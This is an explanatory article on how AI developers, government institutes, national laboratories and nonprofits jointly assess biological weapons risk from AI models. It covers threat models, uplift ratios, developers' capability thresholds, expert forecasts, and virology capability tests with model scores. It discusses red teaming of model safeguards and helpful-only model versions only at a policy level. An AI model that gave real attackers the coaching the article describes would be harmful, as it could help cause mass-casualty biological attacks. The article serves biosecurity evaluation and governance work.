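# Biodefense collaboration between AI developers, governments, national laboratories and NGOs

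## The partners, their roles and the basic terms

Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and treating disease spread on purpose. Most of its tools, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, also help against natural outbreaks. Companies that build advanced AI models have joined this work over the past few years, because a model that explains to a vaccine researcher why an experiment failed could give the same explanation to someone planning an attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes two dangers: models could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, and help highly skilled people make weapons.

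A single organisation cannot easily judge the size of those dangers alone, so OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other developers work with government testing institutes, national laboratories, universities, consultancies and nonprofit biosecurity groups. Some of these partners also use the models for defence, such as to look for treatments or detect new pathogens early.

In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of red teaming by outside biosecurity experts. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the faults. In July 2024 OpenAI and the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to study AI in laboratory work. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its British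 counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI held a biodefense summit in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the company announced Rosalind Biodefense, one of that year's programmes for defensive use, in May 2026.

### What each side lacks

AI developers know their own models but usually know little about weapons. OpenAI wrote that most people who are good at breaking AI models lack the biology to judge whether the answers they extract are harmful, and that most biologists have no practice at breaking models. OpenAI uses both groups for red teaming and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests.

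Before any test, someone has to write a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, through which stages, and where AI could help. Governments have much of the experience this requires, but part of it is secret, so a company cannot check its assumptions against that part unless its staff are allowed to read it. OpenAI has some researchers with security clearances. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says they will advise on AI safety in the nuclear-security part of OpenAI's partnership with the laboratories. On biology, the company concedes that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon.

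Testing whether a chatbot's advice lets a beginner carry out a procedure requires a laboratory, which most software companies don't have. The US national laboratories have the facilities and roughly 15,000 scientists, which is why OpenAI turned to Los Alamos. Universities and biotechnology firms supply unpublished data, which is also scarce. Such data is useful because a model may have seen published answers in training, in which case a correct reply proves little. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released that September, OpenAI built three new tests on experimental results that its scientific collaborators had not yet published.

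A developer with its own virologists and laboratory would still be judging its own product with a launch date approaching. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside partners provide evidence but have no vote. Anthropic has gone slightly further. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has since April been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and it has the power to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

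Outside testers cannot buy access to a model before its release, and the released version refuses many of the questions they need to ask. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 63% of a sixty-question test of hands-on knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between those figures, and a tester who has only the public version cannot tell where. A developer can narrow the range by giving testers access to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

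Each kind of partner has typical interests of its own:

| Partner | Brings | Wants | Risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Unreleased models, helpful-only versions, engineers, money | Credible evidence before a launch; scientific and commercial use of its models | Delay, unwelcome findings, leaks about the model or its safeguards |
| Government institute (CAISI, UK AISI) | Public authority, links to security agencies, testers with nothing to sell | Early sight of new capabilities; evidence for policy | Losing access that companies grant voluntarily; seeming to certify a product |
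| National laboratory (Los Alamos) | Working laboratories, weapons specialists, staff with clearances, supercomputers | Better research tools; knowledge of emerging threats | Exposing sensitive information to a company; reliance on one supplier |
| Nonprofit (SecureBio) | Specialist biologists, its own tests, a public voice | Stronger safeguards; influence over developers' practice | Losing access after criticism; dependence on a few funders |
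| Contractor (Gryphon Scientific) | Staff for a defined job, such as writing questions or running a trial | Fees and repeat work | Pressure to please the client; confidentiality terms that block publication |
| Philanthropic funder | Money for studies that no company has a reason to pay for | Public evidence; lower risk of catastrophe | Paying the same small circle of experts on every side of a question; grantees' findings that help attackers |

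These interests conflict over publication. Biosecurity research produces information hazards, true information whose publication could help someone do harm. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get non-public ideas about threats from its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group, according to a passage the blogger Turner quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI published an overall verdict and withheld the specific findings. That seems sensible, but it means everyone else has to take the verdict on trust.

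SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes virology tests for AI models, has been able to speak more freely. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused a smaller share of high-risk prompts than the best models do. The report also thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test. It is unclear whether SecureBio can stay this candid while it needs further invitations to test models.

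### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Researchers often give it as a ratio of success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the model) ÷ (success rate without it)

In an invented example, 200 beginners attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory exercise, half with only the internet and half with the internet and a model. Two people succeed in the first group and eight in the second. The uplift is 8% ÷ 2%, or 4. This ratio doesn't show that the absolute difference is six percentage points, or that 92 of the 100 people with the model still fail.

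If another two hundred beginners were given an easier exercise, and 50 of the hundred without the model succeeded compared with 75 of the hundred with it, the uplift would be only 1.5 but the difference would be 25 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but the model appears to matter more for the difficult exercise when measured by the ratio and more for the easier one when measured by the difference.

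Ratios are also a poor measure of uplift when many people, or very few, succeed without the model. If half succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the model is. If nobody does, the ratio is undefined. When successes are few, a small change in their number can change the ratio a lot. One more success among the people without the model would have cut the fourfold uplift above to 2.7.

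The difference is usually more useful than the ratio for estimating actual danger, because one can multiply it by the number of people who might try. If fifty people a year made a serious attempt, a difference of six percentage points would mean three more successes. But the ratio is easier to apply across groups with different starting skills, so a good study reports both, along with the raw counts.

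"Uplift" is also used more loosely. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) apply the word to AI that lets people do complex research faster and with less expertise, without defining it as a ratio. They warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, and they want separate figures for different users. A lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting. A state programme already has high capability, so its relative gain may be small, but they point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because the programme has the specialists and equipment to exploit it.

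### Dual-use knowledge and hands-on skill

Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI gives virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering as examples of dual-use requests. Chan and colleagues' review describes a clear case from chemistry, in which researchers turned a drug-discovery model into a generator of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

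A developer that refused every dual-use request would lose its scientific users. As a compromise, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level explanations but not step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting. Its other safeguards include automatic filters (classifiers), monitoring and account controls. Withholding details also hinders legitimate researchers who want them. Developers try to reduce this problem through trusted access, which gives vetted institutions capabilities that the public does not get.

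OpenAI withholds troubleshooting help because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. For example, an experienced technician may see that a cell culture is unhealthy but be unable to explain how. People acquire this skill in a wet lab, where they handle real biological materials. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for a would-be attacker is learning wet-lab skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. If so, a model adds little danger by supplying textbook information but a good deal by coaching a struggling beginner.

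Chan and colleagues conclude that the uplift seen so far is mostly in digital tasks and that physical execution is still a substantial barrier. They also cite an analysis for the view that the field exaggerates the tacit-knowledge barrier. This disagreement is probably the most consequential in the subject, because much of the reassurance about current models depends on that barrier.

### Capability thresholds

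A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in a developer's safety policy, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry, High and Critical.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is a more capable person than the everyday word suggests. Many studies use "novice" for someone with little or no laboratory experience, though their exact definitions differ. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done otherwise, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A trial that lets its control group use today's internet has a stronger baseline, so it may underestimate uplift as OpenAI defines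 it.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to an agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. It also qualifies if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before external release at the High threshold, and to halting further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

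This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But it kept using the same two levels, and rated GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November as High in biology. With the November release, OpenAI also wrote that it was beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical level, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

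Anthropic distinguishes its thresholds by whether the weapon is novel. CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") concerns non-novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model has reached CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating the threat, whereas CB-1 also covers deployment. Both companies are concerned with large-scale harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

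CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and its wording has changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A later version referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy, in force since 26 May 2026, sets the threshold at a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, as paraphrased in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. On its face, though, replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than assisting a competent team, so a model might meet the older threshold but not the newer one.

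None of these definitions contains a number. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the definition of High for leaving unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. So even when a study measures uplift precisely, people can still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

Developers have often applied safeguards before they were sure these were needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI applied its High safeguards anyway. GPT-6 Astra scored above the levels OpenAI had set on three of four relevant tests, and the company again called its High rating precautionary, adding that wet-lab studies might change it. For CB-2, uncertainty has had the opposite effect. Anthropic judged in 2026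 that its Mythos 5 model met CB-1 but fell short of CB-2, though it added protections in response to both. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, published by gentic.news, describes this decision, argues that poor measurement biases such judgements towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels.

### The forms a partnership takes

Consultation is the lightest form of collaboration, in which the developer asks for advice but remains free to ignore it. For example, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing provisional pass marks for its newest biology tests. A contract buys a defined piece of work, such as a question set or a laboratory trial, and the client usually decides what becomes public. A grant gives the recipient more say over the research question and the write-up. Grants come from foundations and sometimes from developers, whose funding still creates a conflict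 of interest, though a milder one than under a contract.

Government agreements vary widely. Some let an institute test models before release. Under a January 2025 agreement with the US National Laboratories, OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Governments can also influence developers outside formal testing. OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

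The main industry body in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, an association through which competing AI developers can pool their knowledge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it, along with the US government and the European Commission, as a source of input on risk. The Forum has plenty of technical knowledge, but its members are the companies that make the models being assessed.

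In-kind support is support other than money, such as access to a model, computing time or unpublished data. It can be worth more than a grant, since only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, and it can make researchers dependent on the provider in a way that a list of funders will not show. In a single study, a foundation may pay, a nonprofit may design the trial, a contractor may run the laboratory and a developer may lend the model. It is useful to know who chose the study's question and who could have stopped publication.

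## Expert judgement: threat models, meetings and forecasts

Expert opinion is usually the first evidence a partnership produces, and developers use it to decide what later tests should measure.

### From a worry to a test

Specialists build a threat model by narrowing a vague worry in steps. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the nonprofit research group GovAI, explains his choices more fully than most. He starts with the actor, and his candidates range from one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree to world-class teams with state backing and budgets in the billions. He picks individuals and groups of up to five who want to start an epidemic. An epidemic could kill more people than most other biological attacks, and such small groups are among the least able to cause one today, so an AI model could increase their ability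 the most. His estimates leave out states and larger groups, so he suggests reading them as a lower bound on the total danger.

OpenAI made a similar choice. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company worried more about people replicating threats that experts already know than about new threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. In its May 2025 threshold, Anthropic described its imagined attacker in more detail, as someone who has funding and up to a year but starts without specialised expertise.

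The specialists then split the attacker's path into broad stages and judge which ones stop most people. Righetti drew on published research and interviews, and he notes for each judgement how far experts agree and how much evidence they have. For the stages he rates as hard, agreement is only medium and the evidence is limited. He next asks where a model could help, for example by coaching a beginner through laboratory work. The last step is to specify a result that would show the model helps. For coaching, Righetti's test is a randomised trial in which using models raises the share of science graduates who complete a specified laboratory procedure within three months by 10 percentage points.

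The reason for judging the stages separately becomes clear with some invented numbers. Suppose a path has four stages, and a certain kind of attacker would get through them with chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4. The chance of completing the whole path is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.009

or slightly under 1%. A model that gives perfect help at the first stage raises 0.9 to 1, and the product only to 0.010. A model that doubles the chance at the third stage, from 0.05 to 0.10, raises the product to 0.018, even though nine in ten people still fail there. So a developer that tested only the first stage could record a flawless performance and learn almost nothing about the danger.

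When a model helps at several stages, the effects multiply. If the model that doubled the third chance also raised the fourth from 0.4 to 0.6, the product would be 0.027, three times the original. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. No single slice blocks every attempt, and removing one doesn't guarantee success, but removing two can raise the chance of success much more than removing either alone.

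This multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that people who pass one stage are no more or less likely than others to pass the next. That is rarely true, because some people are more skilled, richer or more stubborn than others. If two stages each stop half of all attempts, independence gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But suppose half the people are determined and have a 0.9 chance of passing each stage, while the other half give up easily and have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is still 0.5, but the share who pass both is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41. The model's safeguards can also make the stages dependent, since someone who has got around them for one stage can probably do so for the next.

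One remedy is to estimate each stage only for people who have passed the ones before it. Another is to treat different kinds of people separately, as Righetti does by education. He also estimates that, of the would-be attackers willing to put in a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. If he is right, a model that helps only those who would work for a year anyway would change little. To change more, it would have to speed up the work enough that people who would give up after a few months finish before then.

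Righetti's full calculation multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money, their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of avoiding detection and overcoming other practical obstacles, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. He puts the present chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. That would rise to about 1% if models passed his coaching test and also helped with planning, and nobody added safeguards. Much of the increase comes from the size of the population. He counts roughly 20 million science graduates with enough money, so a rise of ten percentage points in laboratory success would give two million more people the skill.

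Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the estimates and gave a median increase from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's own 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. I would tell a policymaker that the calculation is useful for identifying which assumptions matter but is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) turned a threat model into a test at Amazon, working with the outside firm Nemesys Insights. They made each stage after the choice of weapon and target part of a written planning exercise, set a minimum and a maximum level of education for participants, and had experts grade the plans stage by stage. Before collecting any data, they defined material uplift as a statistically significant improvement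 of at least 10% of the grading scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The results for the biological plans did not meet that standard. Few threat models are developed into a test with a threshold set in advance, which prevents a company from quietly changing the threshold after seeing the results.

### Whom the developers ask

OpenAI says it consulted outside experts "at every stage" of its preparations. Specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism first helped shape its threat model, tests and usage policies. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology then helped create and check the data for its evaluations, and red teamers with expertise in the field later attacked the finished safeguards. OpenAI describes the kinds of expert it consulted but names no individuals, so outsiders cannot tell whose advice it took or rejected.

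At least one piece of this work seems to have changed a design. According to Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, OpenAI and its advisers concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions to a model. OpenAI therefore looked for suspicious patterns over time as well as blocking single dangerous requests. Teran is a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. Her article is admiring and relies on OpenAI's own account of its process.

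OpenAI invited what it called a select group of government researchers and nonprofits to its biodefense summit in July 2025. The announced agenda was to explore dual-use risks, share progress and look at how OpenAI's models could speed up research. The company also wanted closer partnerships with the US and allied governments. Afterwards, Teran wrote that the participants had explored biodefense uses of the models, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. That wording suggests the meeting was mostly about applications. OpenAI does not seem to have published a participant list, proceedings or conclusions, so it is hard to say what the summit achieved.

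A meeting on this subject can leave a better record. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, held a roundtable in Washington in June 2025 with more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the date, the funder (the Future of Life Institute, which also co-hosted), the main disagreements and the background papers. It attributes no opinion to a named participant and contains nothing resembling instructions for making a biological weapon, but it was published seven months after the meeting.

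Anthropic's early consultations were expert red teaming exercises. Gupta and colleagues object that a 2024 assessment by the company relied on qualitative judgement, with no control group and no statistical threshold set in advance. Their criticism is partly fair, though they work for a competitor and were promoting their own method. Experts can still find dangerous answers through red teaming, but they can't show how many ordinary users would get those answers, or whether the answers would help those users more than a search engine would.

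Google DeepMind consulted what it called a broad community of experts before releasing AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Its *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) describes earlier discussions of AI and biosecurity as rare and often limited to a handful of people. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs set out a joint approach to preventing misuse and helping governments and scientists use AI against outbreaks. DeepMind claims more than 15 partnerships of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. That number shows how much participation has grown, but not what the partners advised.

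The Frontier Model Forum does the same work across companies. Its members and outside specialists try to agree on threat models, tests and thresholds. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from May 2025, found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI shared one core threshold: significant help for people with limited scientific expertise. OpenAI's High level is an example of this threshold.

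The companies agreed less on the details. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta with what is publicly available now. The companies fully agreed only on the need to measure help for low-skilled people, although several also had thresholds for experts. Since these companies can read one another's policies and draw on many of the same advisers, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be.

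NTI's AIxBio Global Forum gives experts, policymakers and others, including people from outside the industry and from more countries, a place to work together on AI and biology. In a July 2025 statement associated with the Forum and published by NTI (2025), signatories called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop governance mechanisms and technical guardrails. Their affiliations are listed only for identification, so signing does not commit their employers. A forum like this can spread shared expectations, but it has no unreleased models to test and no power over their launch.

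Organisers mostly choose participants by invitation and reputation. Gupta and colleagues, however, published unusually specific criteria for their 67 graders. Technical graders needed an advanced or finished doctorate in a relevant field, weapons expertise or, for the nuclear and radiological plans, decades of reactor work. Operational graders needed comparable research on terrorism or organised crime, or typically at least ten years of military, intelligence or police work on those subjects. The graders did not know which plans had involved a model, and an extra grader joined when two disagreed too widely. Most meetings lack these safeguards. People who accept an invitation to an AI biosecurity workshop probably take the danger more seriously than biologists who decline, and the same people often take part in several supposedly separate exercises.

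Information hazards further limit what is published. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* commits the Forum to publishing only after domain experts have reviewed the material. The Forum is also concerned about attention hazards, in which a publication does harm by drawing notice to a danger. OpenAI withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. Several participants in the Washington roundtable proposed making general findings public and sharing sensitive details only with selected readers. Righetti shows how much can be made public. His calculation is available as a web tool in which readers can replace his assumptions with their own.

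### The dispute over what stops attackers

Specialists who attend the same meetings disagree about which stage of the chain has the 0.05 probability. Some think the main barrier is now information, broadly defined to include expert judgement, while others think it is hands-on skill, materials and organisation, which a chatbot cannot provide.

The case for information starts with failed experiments, which used to take years of training or a patient mentor to diagnose. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that models are making parts of that judgement available to people without the training. If a beginner can describe or photograph what went wrong and get a good diagnosis, then some of what biologists call tacit knowledge could always have been put into words, but only a few busy people had it.

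In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models beat expert baselines on several sets of computer-based biology tasks. The models often did better still when working alone, which suggests the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. More practice or a better interface might therefore increase uplift without any improvement in the models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) adds that AI agents can choose and operate specialist software for a user. An agent can therefore be dangerous without advancing biology if it makes existing tools usable by more people.

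The opposing case is that knowledge alone is not enough to make a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) treats knowledge as one part of a longer chain, and describes a RAND experiment in which teams with a model and the internet did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives this view some support. By an estimate that Righetti cites, the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, enough to buy equipment and textbooks, yet it failed several times to make biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin. Some participants in the Washington roundtable made the related point that biology is variable, so a plausible answer from a model may not produce a reliable result in the lab.

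Aum's failure can also be read as evidence that information is the barrier. On this reading, the cult had money and equipment but lacked a good adviser, which a model might provide. The RAND teams used models from 2023, and one roundtable participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

The main disagreement is over how much of a skilled biologist's help AI models can provide through text, images and perhaps live video, and to whom. A complete beginner may need practice that no explanation can replace, while a graduate with some laboratory experience may need only the explanation, so both sides could be right about different people. For beginners doing laboratory work, the evidence so far favours those who stress skill. It is much less informative about graduates, and the models keep improving.

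Specialists seem to have become less certain. Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research held two biosecurity workshops two years apart. CGSR (2026) reports that participants in the first were relatively clear about the dangers from state programmes, accidents and malicious groups. By 2026 those dangers remained, but participants were more aware of how much they did not know.

### Forecasts against a result

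Threat models are hard to check because the events they describe are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has found ways to check parts of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, think-tank researchers and people who had attended major AI biosecurity workshops, and about 78% had doctorates. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but the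 Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Righetti used this survey as one of his sources, so his estimates and the Institute's are not independent confirmation of each other.

The second study had a laboratory result to test against. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running the randomised trial of beginners described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Before the results came out, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would finish all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median answers:

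| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The actual percentages correspond to about five successful participants in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the true rate in the internet group could plausibly be 12%, but a true rate of 27% in the AI group would be surprising. Chance is therefore much less likely to explain the forecasters' error about AI.

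The virologists did worst overall, mainly because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with the internet alone. They expected AI to add ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The samples were small, and none of the differences between groups of forecasters that Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the same ranking appeared more than 75% of the time.

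Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test and overestimated how much models would help with laboratory work. A threat model that infers danger directly from test scores would contain both errors.

The second survey also asked how likely a human-caused outbreak, including one from a laboratory accident, was to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18%, only slightly below the overall median.

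The first group had said that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the best virologists on the written test. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the new group's median was still 0.3%. Although the two surveys used different groups and different definitions of an outbreak, the gap is a reason to be careful with forecasts of what the risk will be if AI gains a particular ability.

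Parry and colleagues then asked what people would think if a repeat of the trial came out differently. With 5% of the AI group succeeding, the median outbreak risk was 0.3%. With 25% it was 0.7%, and with 50% it was 1.3%. These three medians lie close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (success rate of the AI group)

A tenfold increase in beginners' success therefore raises the estimated risk only about fourfold. The line implies that roughly 0.2 percentage points of the risk would remain even if no beginner succeeded, presumably because states, trained scientists and accidents would still pose a risk. The line is only a rough fit to group medians, but it is plausible because more people would get through one stage of the chain while the other stages and other actors stayed the same.

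Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, but a footnote gives the original median for all 77 as 0.2%, so the size of the drop depends on which forecasters are counted.

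The range of opinion narrowed much more than the median moved. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the forecasters seeing both the result and each other's answers. The design cannot separate the two effects, which matters because copying would make the forecasts more alike without making them better informed. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast for the AI group was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a gap of about one participant in a trial of the same size. For 2030 the median was 11%. The forecasters now agreed closely on a figure near the last result for models none of them had seen, although many of them had just been wrong by a factor of five about the same experiment.

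## Tests written and run with outside biologists

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written test, with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Federal University of ABC in Brazil. AI overtook virologists on it years earlier than most forecasters expected. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at how eight AI developers test for biological danger and found that the VCT was among the three public tests that appeared most often in their safety reports.

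### How the virology test works

Virologists wrote the test's questions from practical experience. Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the team wanted questions a web search would not answer, including some about images and some about things senior colleagues teach in person. Each question describes an experiment and asks what has gone wrong or what to do next. Other specialists then review the question. The test covers dual-use methods but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

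The first version had 322 questions, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. A revision from July 2026 has 279, of which 107 need no image.

Each question lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a person or model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one:

score = (questions with exactly the right selection) ÷ (all questions)

Guessing hardly helps, since four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false, and ten allow 1,024. But requiring every statement to be judged correctly also magnifies small differences in knowledge. If every question had six statements, someone who judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, would score 0.78⁶, or about 23%. Someone who was right 90% of the time would score 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Experts and current models score close to these two figures, respectively, so the models' lead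 in knowledge may be much smaller than their scores suggest.

To set the baseline, SecureBio gave experts questions from their own fields that they had not seen before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI models or colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. The comparison favours the experts because a model has to answer questions from every field, but it also disadvantages them because a virologist with a failed experiment would normally consult colleagues and spend more than half an hour on the problem. The low baseline could also mean that competent people would dispute some of the official answers, though expert review makes this less likely.

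In June 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and an updated version scored 33.6% that October. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. The best model outscored 94% of the expert virologists. The research team sent its results to the major developers months before publishing them. xAI responded with a risk framework that mentioned possible safeguards for virology questions, OpenAI pointed to new protections on its latest models, and Anthropic included VCT scores in its safety reports. Google declined to comment.

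In 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, without the software that OpenAI wraps around the model for coding work, and it scored about 54%. The newest published scores are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares thirteen of them on the text-only questions. Beam scored 52%, and GLM-5.2 had the highest score at 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. With only 107 questions, a different selection could easily have moved any of these scores by nine percentage points, so the models' order is much less certain than their lead over the experts.

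I find the open-weight results more worrying than another record set by a company that can monitor its users. Once people download a model, its developer can't see what they ask it or close their accounts.

### Other question sets and saturation

A test is saturated when most good models score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that two of the three most common public tests were already largely saturated. These were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions they compared to a science quiz, and LAB-Bench, which covers general research tasks. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its writers inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble the mistakes people really make, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

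The VCT was the exception, and it still leaves room for improvement. SecureBio has since added several harder or broader question sets. Reflection AI reports these results for the thirteen open-weight models:

| Test | What it covers | Text-only questions | Human reference | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% (experts) | 56.4% |
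| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of concern | 100 | 31% (above the median expert) | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% (above the median expert) | 59.3% |
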